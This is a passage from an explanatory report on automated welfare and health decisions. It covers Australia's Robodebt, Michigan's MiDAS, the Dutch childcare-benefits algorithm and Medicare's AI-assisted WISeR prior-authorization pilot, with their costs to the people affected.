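The department argued in its defence that people could replace the average with their real earnings. In pilots in 2015, about 60% of people did not respond. The department wrote to the addresses or online accounts it had on record, but the wages could be five years old, and many people had moved or had stopped checking messages about benefits. Its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed down.

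The department also made it hard to ask for help by deliberately leaving the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

Replying did not protect people who misunderstood the question. Many confirmed the yearly total because it was right, and the software then averaged it. The commission found that they had no warning of this. Moynihan's *Robodebt* gives a slightly different account, in which a long page of legal text ended by stating that clicking "Next" meant admitting the overpayment. In both accounts, a person could accept a debt without realising it.

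By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. It publicly defended its letters by pointing out that about 80% of them had resulted in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the 80% included false debts produced by averaging.

### Warnings from staff and lawyers

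Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw that the new process did not collect the information she needed to investigate a mismatch or calculate a debt. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. Campbell emailed staff the same day to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The commission found that this was false, and that Campbell had failed to engage with the concerns of Taylor and another whistleblower.

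Other staff gave similar accounts anonymously. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) reports that one former employee said colleagues had objected to averaging from the first day, and that managers had told them to "shut up and just do our job". Another said they had stopped questioning decisions they knew were wrong because they were exhausted. Nobody can properly check an anonymous account, and the commission cautioned that its evidence from staff might not reflect everyone's experience. But Taylor's emails leave little doubt that managers had heard the main objection.

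The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the agency consult frontline staff while it designs new programmes, and that managers have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback. Taylor had noticed the fault and reported it to the right people, but they kept the programme going.

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for that law, had already warned that averaging might not comply with it. The proposal that went to Cabinet ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

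Outside bodies did not stop the programme either. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the system's debts were accurate given the available information. Officials had first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him and then explained it away. Some members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them.

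Two court cases in 2019 forced a change. In the first, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. It then asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. He said that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and closed the programme in June 2020.

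In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 during work on the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who had put the proposal to Cabinet. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

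### What Robodebt cost

Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the Robodebt programme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Carney, a law professor and former appeals tribunal member, was among the members who ruled against income averaging. The commission's overview lists refunds of A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Carney treats the A$1.751 billion as the total for both refunds and cancelled debts, so adding the two figures may count the refunds twice.

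People harmed by the scheme also brought a class action, which the government settled for about A$112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people had registered, which gives an average of A$3,800 each. The law firm expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

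The programme also failed to save money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the commission estimated that the programme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million before the second settlement. Some of the cost was for temporary staff hired to answer questions that the website was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Michigan: automatic findings of fraud

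Michigan accused people of fraud using software that relied on averages similar to those behind Robodebt's debt notices. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. It also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators, according to Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*.

MiDAS spread a worker's earnings for a three-month quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. Her average for the quarter is about $460 a week, so the software calculates that she earned $460 in each week for which she truthfully reported no earnings. There were also errors from missing data, because the agency had not transferred its old records accurately and MiDAS did not take in some recent paper documents.

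When MiDAS found a mismatch, it posted a questionnaire in the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. Because it looked back up to six years, many of these people had stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to log in. The agency did not write, email or phone to tell them. If a claimant missed the deadline or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud. No employee considered whether the person had lied or made an honest mistake.

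A fraud finding ended any current benefits at once. The agency then sent a letter demanding repayment, often to the wrong address, and the claimant had 30 days to appeal. Most people found out after the deadline. More than 90% of calls to the agency's helpline went unanswered. Much of this account comes from a federal appeals court ruling, which in places quotes the claimants' own complaint. But the agency's later reversals support the central claim that the software flagged fraud where there was none.

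Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud. It demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. The state's annual income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million. Judges who heard the appeals noticed problems, and one wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". According to Gilman, these appeals had given the agency enough warning by 2014, but it stopped only in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a lawsuit and the press.

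### Who found that 93% of the accusations were wrong

The best-known figures about MiDAS come from a 2016 review that overturned 20,965 fraud findings and upheld 1,462, a reversal rate of 93%. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, had asked for the review, Associated Press (2017) reported.

The agency seems to have carried out the review itself. It told FOX 17 that it had just finished reviewing 22,427 cases (*State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016), and Gilman's main text also says the agency did the work. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) adds that the US Department of Labor took part. The appeals court, which Gilman quotes in a footnote, credited Michigan's Auditor General, the state's independent auditor, apparently by mistake.

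The 93% figure is probably not too high for the cases the agency reviewed, because an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own errors. It does not apply to all 53,633 cases that MiDAS flagged, since the review covered only those the computer had decided alone. A reversal means only that the agency no longer alleged fraud, so some of the people accused might still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

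The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had re-examined roughly half of them and reversed 44%, according to FOX 17's *Michigan reviews, overturns more unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Staff involvement may not explain why this rate was lower than the earlier 93%, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Even with staff involved, around 6,000 findings in the re-examined half were wrong.

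By the end of its review in August 2017, the agency had examined more than 62,000 cases in which the person had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them (70%) and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). If the agency had treated the lack of an appeal as a sign of guilt, it would have left those findings in place.

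Michigan also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, and a 2017 law now requires human involvement in fraud findings. A class action against the agency was not settled until 2024, for $20 million. Two of the system's private contractors settled a separate case for a total of $180,000. A third case, for people who had to repay money before the agency resolved their appeals, led to a proposed settlement of $55 million.

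### The Netherlands: risk scores and unequal suspicion

The errors in Robodebt and MiDAS both involved income. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, part of the problem was which parents the system flagged. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using an algorithm to look for fraud among parents who received help with childcare costs. The algorithm associated low income and ethnic-minority background with a higher risk of fraud, and dual nationality was one of its inputs.

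Gilman cites a finding by European equality bodies that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times more likely to come under suspicion of fraud. That ratio covers everyone under suspicion, guilty or innocent, so it cannot by itself show how many more false alarms one group suffered. If the same ratio held among honest parents, and the authority wrongly flagged 20 of every 1,000 honest parents of Dutch descent, it would wrongly flag about 70 of every 1,000 honest parents of foreign descent. To measure the actual difference, the authority would have to count the flags that turned out to be wrong in each group.

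The authority accused as many as 30,000 parents of fraud and demanded repayments that often came to thousands of euros. Parents had to prove their innocence, but could not find out why they were suspected or which document was missing. Most of the accusations came from administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting. A parliamentary investigation criticised an attitude of mistrust based on the assumption that 80% of recipients were cheating. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

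A score can create this kind of inequality even if it doesn't use nationality. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 10,000 claimants, 2% of whom cheat. If investigators have checked 10% of claimants in the first and 20% in the second, they will have found about 20 cheats in the first and 40 in the second. Software trained on the number of known cheats will rate the second neighbourhood as twice as risky. Investigators will then return there and find more cases that seem to confirm the score. An agency can avoid this by also checking a random sample of claims, which shows how common fraud is among people the software would not have picked.

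Gilman cites Human Rights Watch's work on failures of fraud-detection algorithms outside the Netherlands, in Denmark, France and Spain. In India, one such system wrongly recorded slum residents as car owners, and another recorded several thousand living people as dead. The people affected had to prove that the records were wrong, and even when they did, officials often accepted the software's result.

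### The agencies' case: fraud is real and a flag is only a start

The US Government Accountability Office estimates that between $100 billion and $135 billion in pandemic unemployment insurance was lost to fraud. Michigan alone paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. The agency had switched off a detection tool called Fraud Manager for a time, and the governor ordered it to use that tool or a similar one consistently. An agency that gives up automated checks after a scandal like MiDAS may therefore lose more money to fraud.

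The type of fraud affects which checks are useful. Much of the pandemic money went to organised criminals who claimed in other people's names, sometimes with bots that filed in several states. Comparing old wage records with old claims does little against them, because by then they have the money and the name on the claim belongs to a victim. In Australia, the royal commission found that welfare fraud was tiny. Some people with irregular earnings received too much, and the department was entitled to look for overpayments. But its officers had already checked the files with the largest mismatches for each year, so they had probably recovered most of the overpaid money.

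Agencies also argue that a flag only starts an inquiry. Officials at Human Services repeatedly described averaging as a "last resort" for people who had not taken the chance to give better information. That defence would be reasonable if most people had received the letter, understood it and still had their payslips. If 60% of people fail to reply, as in the 2015 pilots, then 2,940 of the 4,900 honest claimants in the earlier illustration will get a debt or a fraud finding without anyone looking at their evidence. People flagged by MiDAS had even less chance to respond, because its questionnaires went to accounts that many no longer used.

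The promised savings also depended on not making inquiries. Australia's old method needed an officer for each file, which limited it to about 20,000 a year. Robodebt could cover about 14 times as many mismatches for each year of wages only because it replaced the officer's work with an average and left the rest to the recipient. In an inquiry report quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2022), Economic Justice Australia, a welfare-rights body, argued that income matching should "only ever be used as a starting point" for investigation by compliance officers. An agency that accepted this would have to flag no more cases than its staff could investigate.

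Michigan's governor asked for something closer to a real inquiry when she ordered the agency to use Fraud Manager, which flags unusual claims for review before payment. The state's AI tool for food-aid cases also checks them before payment. If a flag is wrong, the claimant does not face a demand for money already spent. But someone who has just lost a job must manage without benefits until the review ends, and claimants have alleged in court that the agency continues to freeze benefits improperly.

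## AI review of medical requests in Medicare

A new Medicare pilot can delay patients' treatment. Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs directly, mostly lets doctors treat first and bill afterwards. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington who want to be sure of payment have had to request approval before providing 13 kinds of treatment. Private companies use AI to review the requests. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), should run until the end of 2031.

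The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, picked treatments that it considers prone to waste or fraud. They include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, neck fusion surgery and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. Unnecessary surgery can also injure people, so a wrongful approval may harm the patient as well as waste money. But some patients benefit from these treatments, and a wrongful denial can leave them in pain for weeks.

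### From request to answer

CMS chose six contractors, one for each state, from the 66 companies whose applications EFF, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, has since published. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* and its request for applications describe the process:

1. The provider fills in a form with the patient's details, the codes for the treatment and diagnosis, and the number of treatments planned over 120 days. It attaches visit notes, test results, a record of what the patient has already tried and the reasons for this treatment.
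2. The provider sends the request to the contractor, usually through an online portal. It can also use the regional company that processes its Medicare bills, which passes the request on.
3. The contractor compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Its software may approve a request without human involvement, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial.
4. The contractor should answer within three days, or within two if a delay could endanger the patient's life or health. The answer comes with a tracking number that the provider later puts on the bill.

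An approval is provisional, so Medicare still checks the bill. After a denial, the provider can resubmit the request with better evidence as often as it likes, and can ask to discuss the case with one of the contractor's clinicians.

The provider can also go ahead despite the denial, but must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. The claims processor then refuses the bill, and the provider or patient can appeal. Neither can appeal before that refusal, so the provider has to deliver the treatment first and risk bearing the cost. If the provider won't take that risk, the patient depends on a new request to the contractor that issued the denial.

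CMS calls prior authorization optional because a provider may skip it. If the provider does, the contractor still reviews the bill after treatment and before payment. That review can take weeks or months.

### How a denial earns money

Medicare pays its regional claims processors for the cost of their reviews. It pays WISeR contractors a share of what their denials save. The formula in the request for applications amounts to this:

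payment = share × lasting denials × average past bill × (1 − usual denial rate) × quality adjustment

A lasting denial is one that no later approval or successful appeal has reversed. The usual denial rate is the share of such bills that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary before the pilot, and it keeps contractors from earning money on savings that would have happened anyway. Suppose the contractor's share is 10%, the average bill is $5,000 and the usual denial rate is 3%. Before any quality adjustment, each lasting denial earns:

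10% × $5,000 × 97% = $485

Contractors earn nothing for approving a request. If a contractor denies the same treatment for the same patient several times within 120 days, it is paid only once. CMS holds that payment for up to a year if the provider resubmits the request, and takes it back if an appeal succeeds.

A wrongful denial makes money only if it stands. It may stand because the patient gives up, the provider has no time to try again, or the clinic won't treat without a guarantee of payment. None of these reasons shows that the treatment was unnecessary, but the formula still counts the denial as savings.

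CMS argues that the design discourages wrongful denials. Contractors bear the cost of handling every resubmission, so they have a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS audits their decisions against Medicare's rules, cuts the pay of those with poor quality scores and can remove the worst performers from the pilot.

However, low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to EFF, which obtained CMS's internal guide through a lawsuit. A contractor can make up for a 10% cut by issuing about 11% more lasting denials (0.90 × 1.11 ≈ 1), and for a 5% cut by issuing about 5% more. Removal from the pilot would end all of a contractor's future income from it, so the threat of removal is probably the stronger deterrent, provided that contractors believe CMS would carry it out.

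CMS pays contractors for denials, which gives them an incentive to deny requests but does not prove that any of them acted on it. The incentive also cannot explain the long waits that providers reported, because a contractor earns nothing by leaving a request unanswered.

### A launch with unfinished software

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more on 27 October.

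About a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. It blamed changing requirements and too little time. CMS refused to postpone the launch, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. In April 2026, Innovaccer was still developing or testing some features.

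Patients in Ohio still faced delays despite automatic approval. In a March survey about Innovaccer, one provider reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number while patients had their operations cancelled. Another described three patients crying at the bedside because they had no answer about a procedure to repair broken bones in the spine. If Innovaccer was still approving every request by then, these patients were waiting for approvals they were certain to get.

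Another status report mentioned a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Between January and March, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, describes the letters and the contractors' replies:

| Contractor | What CMS wrote | Written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 6 February: 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
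| Zyter (Arizona) | 27 February: it had sent no decision letters to providers or patients, and might lack a proper process for complaints | Said it had joined a month late, that the problems were technical and that it had met the deadlines since 28 February |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | 20 February: its portal had missed an extended deadline of 5 February; CMS demanded a plan to fix this and threatened to withhold payment | None in the released records |
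| Virtix Health (Washington) | 17 March: providers had received blank or incomplete letters, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None in the released records |

EFF names Virtix, not Innovaccer, as the contractor that had to submit a corrective plan, so CMS may have demanded one from each.

Zyter also said that its technical problems had not affected the clinical review. Even if that is true, a doctor who never receives a decision cannot act on it. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish whether anyone lost necessary care. The letters show that CMS noticed the problems within weeks and pressed the companies to fix them.

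Some of the waiting came from how CMS divided the work. The regional claims processor, not the contractor, issues the tracking numbers. Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice*, a set of answers to providers' questions, says that CMS told contractors to announce decisions before the number was ready, to avoid delaying care. A contractor could therefore meet its three-day limit while the provider still lacked the number it needed for the bill.

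### The denials and the software's part in them

Two contractors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These numbers do not show how many denials were wrong. CMS had picked treatments it suspected of overuse, so it expected contractors to refuse some requests. Many requests may also have lacked a document because providers were new to the process. If the count includes resubmissions, one patient may appear several times.

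Figures from Texas are just as hard to interpret. Healthcare Dive reported EFF's claim, based on a Washington Post article, that contractors there approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review. Of every 100 requests, then, 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those (58%) were approved later. If providers had received denials in those 38 cases, the contractors later judged more than half of the denials to be wrong. But the 62% may be the requests that software approved on its own. The rest would then have gone to a clinician, as CMS's rules require, and the extra approvals would show that the safeguard worked.

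The AI itself might miss a sentence in the notes saying that a patient tried physiotherapy for three months without success. It could then recommend a denial, and the clinician could accept the recommendation without reading the notes. Neither EFF nor Hanson describes such a case in the released records, which mostly document backlogs, missing letters and portals that did not work.

The records do not rule out a fault in the software either, and EFF says little is known about the AI the contractors use. The denial patterns that concerned CMS at Virtix could come from a software fault, from a clinician who reads the rules too strictly, or from one who tends to go along with whatever the software recommends. To tell these apart, CMS would need to compare the software's recommendation, the clinician's decision and an independent clinician's verdict for each request in a random sample. The sample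 would have to include approvals, because providers rarely complain about a wrong approval.

CMS's audits could supply some of this information, but in a June 2026 letter, House Democrats complained that the agency had not released comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

### The cost to hospitals and doctors

Providers pay staff to handle prior authorization requests, even those that are approved, and Medicare does not pay extra for this work. Suppose a clinic makes 100 requests a month and has to resubmit half of them. If each submission takes a nurse half an hour, the work takes 75 hours a month, almost half of a full-time job.

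The most detailed account of this burden comes from Washington State, where the hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April 2026. The office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the pilot, published the results in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Hospitals said they had added staff and were spending more hours on authorizations, though the report gives no dollar figure. They also said that denials often conflicted with clinical criteria and gave no clear reason, which makes it hard to know what to change in a second request.

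Virtix's portal let only the employee who had submitted a request see its progress, so if that person was on holiday, nobody else could check for an answer. Providers also asked Virtix why they had to resend every document with a resubmission, and why they could not correct a mistyped patient number in a request Virtix had dismissed.

According to the survey, treatments that used to take about two weeks now take four to eight. The report describes the four to eight weeks as the time to get approval in one place and the time to complete the procedure in another, so the size of the increase is uncertain. At the University of Washington's hospitals, answers took an average of 15 to 20 days, and almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. Hospitals earn money from these procedures, so they had reason to complain, but CMS's own letters about backlogs make long delays believable.

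One of the patients was Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. Virtix denied his spinal injection on 4 March. The approval came on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. He had offered to pay for the injection himself, but the provider refused while it was contesting the denial. After the injection he could walk again. The reversal suggests that the first decision was wrong or was based on an incomplete file, but it is unclear from the report which.

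In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) also found doctors and patients elsewhere who called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape.

By the summer, Virtix's portal was filling in resubmissions automatically, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*. Providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% learned on 1 June that they would be exempt from the checks for a year. CMS had originally considered 90%. The exemption should relieve providers whose requests almost always succeed, but a provider that receives many wrongful denials will fall below the threshold and have to keep requesting approval.

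### Fewer procedures in the pilot states

The best evidence so far on what WISeR has changed is a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which the medical journal JAMA published on 26 October 2026. They used electronic health records to count procedures in the pilot states and elsewhere during the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports these changes:

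| Treatment | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other treatments in WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned for WISeR but never added | −2% | +5% |

Without the pilot, injections in the pilot states might have grown by 14%, as they did in the other states. Every 100 injections would then have become 114. There were 93, which is 18% fewer. Levin-Scherz estimates the relative fall at about 15% for injections, slightly less than this calculation gives, and about 20% for the other treatments.

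As a check on the result, the third row covers treatments that never entered the pilot, such as deep brain stimulation, which was on CMS's first list but not among the 13 services in force by March. If doctors in the pilot states had been cutting back for an unrelated reason, such as a staff shortage, use of these treatments should have fallen too. The gap between the states for these treatments was small and not statistically significant. It points in the same direction as the main result, so a minor part of the fall may have had another cause, but prior authorization probably accounts for most of it.

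The data include patients who are not in Medicare, which may hide some of the effect. If half of the injections went to people in traditional Medicare and nobody else's care changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among the people the pilot covers.

The effect faded between the first quarter and the second. Providers may have learned what evidence the contractors wanted, or patients who had waited through the winter may have been treated in the spring. Backlogs reduce the number of procedures, as denials do, so part of the early drop may reflect delayed care rather than savings. Full-year results should help show how much of the care was only postponed.

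Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the avoided procedures would have been wasteful, because a count of injections is the same whether the patients who went without had mild backache or could not walk. CMS plans to watch for signs of harm, such as increases in surgery, new painkiller prescriptions, emergency visits and deaths. If none of these rise while the number of injections falls, the case that the avoided injections were unnecessary would be much stronger.

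Earlier CMS programmes provide good evidence that prior authorization can save money without obvious harm. After CMS required it for five outpatient treatments, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of a similar rule for repeated ambulance journeys found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But the regional claims processors that reviewed requests in those programmes are not paid more for denying more requests.

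### The dispute over private Medicare plans

Many older Americans get their Medicare coverage from a private insurer through a Medicare Advantage plan. Prior authorization is much more common in these plans than in traditional Medicare, and the argument about AI began earlier there. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, write that reports of blanket denials made with the help of AI have increased. Insurers have faced class actions and congressional investigations, and important providers have left their networks.

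The lawsuits allege that insurers used AI to deny care improperly, whereas most of the problems documented in WISeR are late or missing answers. The financial incentives are similar, though. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. WISeR brings a version of that incentive into traditional Medicare, where reviewers previously had no stake in the result.

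Approval rates in Medicare Advantage and WISeR are not fairly comparable, because the Medicare Advantage figure covers all kinds of care, while WISeR covers only treatments that CMS already suspected of overuse. Medicare Advantage plans approved 92% of requests fully or partly, against 62% or 84% in Texas under WISeR.

Private plans also wrongly deny care without AI. The House Democrats' letter cites a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general, which found that plans used prior authorization to refuse services that met Medicare's coverage rules. Some states have nevertheless passed laws specifically about AI. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that a growing number of these laws put pressure on health plans to justify how they use it. CMS's main answer, in WISeR and in its promises about private plans, is that a medical professional must review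 every clinical denial.

### Attempts to stop the pilot

CMS introduced WISeR through a notice in July 2025 without submitting the notice to Congress. The health department regards the notice as guidance that Congress has no right to review. The US Government Accountability Office rejected that argument in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* on 12 May 2026. It concluded that the notice is a rule because it imposes new requirements on providers and could affect whether they get paid. CMS should therefore have sent the notice to Congress before it took effect.

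The decision did not suspend the pilot. Opponents in Congress tried to end it, but on 16 July the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against a resolution to repeal WISeR (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

House Republicans were less supportive of the pilot. In June the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, voted unanimously to ban spending on it. Fierce Healthcare's *House Appropriations Committee takes aim at CMS' WISeR pilot* quotes the ban, which covers money from "this Act or any other Act" and would also block similar programmes in traditional Medicare. Congress left the ban out of the stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December 2026. HFMA's *OMB federal grant rule delayed as Congress passes continuing resolution* notes that the ban remained in the House's draft health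 spending bill for 2027.

On 8 December the two chambers still disagreed about what should follow the stopgap, but neither plan, as reported, would stop the WISeR pilot. According to Rosenberg (2026), in *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*, House leaders proposed to extend current funding until 19 March 2027 and to add full-year bills for veterans, military construction and Congress itself, but not the health bill that contains the WISeR ban. The Senate was working on a larger package. *Year-end health deal's winners and losers* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) listed the expected changes that day and did not include WISeR.

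Opponents of WISeR may have a better chance of ending it after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. A House Democratic task force has already recommended ending it. If it survives, CMS may add more companies, regions and treatments. In its public rules from June 2025, CMS says it is trying to exclude care that would be risky to delay, and gives cancer treatment as an example of care too complex for the pilot. But an internal plan from the same month lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. A backlog like those of early 2026 would be far more dangerous for a patient awaiting one of these than for most people WISeR covers now.

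## Who is harmed, and how

Marie Noon paid for her own medicines for months before Michigan approved her Medicaid. A patient with less money might have gone without them. The harm from a wrongful denial grows until someone corrects the error, and the correction usually restores only the benefit.

Suppose a man with diabetes loses his food aid and Medicaid by mistake. Within days he skips meals and runs out of insulin. Within weeks he has spent the rent money on groceries, and a hospital has cancelled his eye operation because nobody will pay for it. After several months he is in debt and his diabetes is out of control. The agency then admits its mistake and pays him the missing food aid. He still owes late fees, his eyesight may not recover, and a landlord who checks his credit record years later may see the missed payments. He may also decide not to apply the next time he needs help. Researchers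 have measured most of these effects, but in separate groups of people, and rarely in people who lost a benefit through a software error.

### The first weeks without food aid

In November 2025, a federal government shutdown delayed SNAP payments for millions of households. The delay shows what a missed payment does to people who are entitled to the money, although software did not cause it. *Lasting impact* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 8,900 SNAP households by Propel, a company that runs an app for them.

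As the payments lapsed, 72% of respondents said they did not have enough food or money for their basic needs. After the money arrived, the figure was still 49%. Depending on the survey date, 40–51% had skipped meals that month and 34–41% had put off essential bills. A woman in Florida bought groceries with money she had set aside for bills, then had to pay late penalties.

These households struggle in ordinary months too. In August, 32% had visited a food pantry in the previous month, compared with up to 47% around the time of the shutdown. The delay may therefore explain only the difference of about 15 percentage points. App users who answer surveys may also differ from other recipients.

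Even a short delay in payments caused hardship. *SNAP recipients' experiences during the 2025 government shutdown* (Adams, Figueroa and Bean, 2026) reports a survey of 55 women caring for young children in South Carolina, where payments came up to 14 days late. Twenty-four of them had turned to new sources of food, mostly food banks, friends and relatives. One had bought groceries on an instalment plan. California restored payments earlier than many states, but 60% of recipients who normally get their money early in the month still got it late, according to UC ANR (2025), the University of California's agriculture division.

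A family that loses SNAP through a software error in an ordinary month may get less help than these households did, because it can't count on a national appeal. The shutdown was national news, and Propel and the charity GiveDirectly sent $12 million to about 238,000 families, or roughly $50 each.

### Months without health cover

Much of the recent evidence on health comes from studies of the period after March 2023, when states resumed Medicaid eligibility checks and more than 20 million people lost coverage. Many of them no longer qualified, so the studies measure the effects of correct and mistaken removals together. Someone who has moved to a job with insurance will probably cope better than someone who is still poor enough to qualify. The averages may therefore understate the harm to people whom states removed by mistake.

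*Coverage and Access Changes During Medicaid Unwinding* surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas, Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. Of those who had lost Medicaid, 51% had delayed care because of the cost, compared with 27% of those who had kept it. Those who had lost it were also more likely to have delayed or skipped medicines (45% compared with 27%). The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but a single survey cannot prove that losing Medicaid caused the whole gap.

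Pharmacy records don't rely on patients' memories. Rome, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Medication Use During Medicaid Continuous Enrollment and Unwinding*, found that after eligibility checks resumed, Medicaid enrolment fell by 4.9% a quarter and prescriptions paid for by Medicaid fell by 3.9% a quarter. Prescriptions for chronic diseases fell by 7.2% a quarter in the 25% of states where enrolment fell most, but did not change significantly in the 25% where it fell least. However, a patient who gets the same pills through an employer's insurance counts as a loss in these data.

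*Trends in Access to Medications for Opioid Use Disorder* (Gupta, James and colleagues, 2025) tracked prescriptions across all payers for buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction and reduces the risk of death. Eight months after the checks resumed, about 46,500 fewer patients were getting it through Medicaid, a fall of 13%. The total number of patients fell by only about 23,900, because more people used commercial insurance or paid for it themselves, which made up for about half of the loss. The total fall understates the shortfall, because the number of patients had previously been rising by about 2,700 a month.

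Losing health cover can also make an existing illness worse. *Losing Medicaid coverage worsens diabetes control within months* (2026) reports a study of more than 39,000 adults at community health centres, in which people with diabetes who had at least two uninsured visits in a row needed more intensive medication and had more complications.

The strongest evidence on deaths concerns people who have both Medicare and Medicaid, who automatically get a subsidy for their medicines. *Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025) compared people who lost Medicaid at different times of the year. Those who lose Medicaid later in the year can keep the subsidy for 13 to 18 months, while those who lose Medicaid slightly earlier lose the subsidy much sooner. The two groups are otherwise similar, so a difference in deaths probably comes from the subsidy.

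The researchers told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that when the subsidy ended, people filled fewer prescriptions and more of them died. The increase in deaths was especially large among people who relied on medicines for conditions such as HIV and chronic lung disease. Penn LDI's *Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality Following Medicaid Disenrollment* estimates the effect of a full year without the subsidy by multiplying the effect of losing two months by six. That assumes the danger grows steadily, so the yearly estimate is less certain than the finding that deaths rose.

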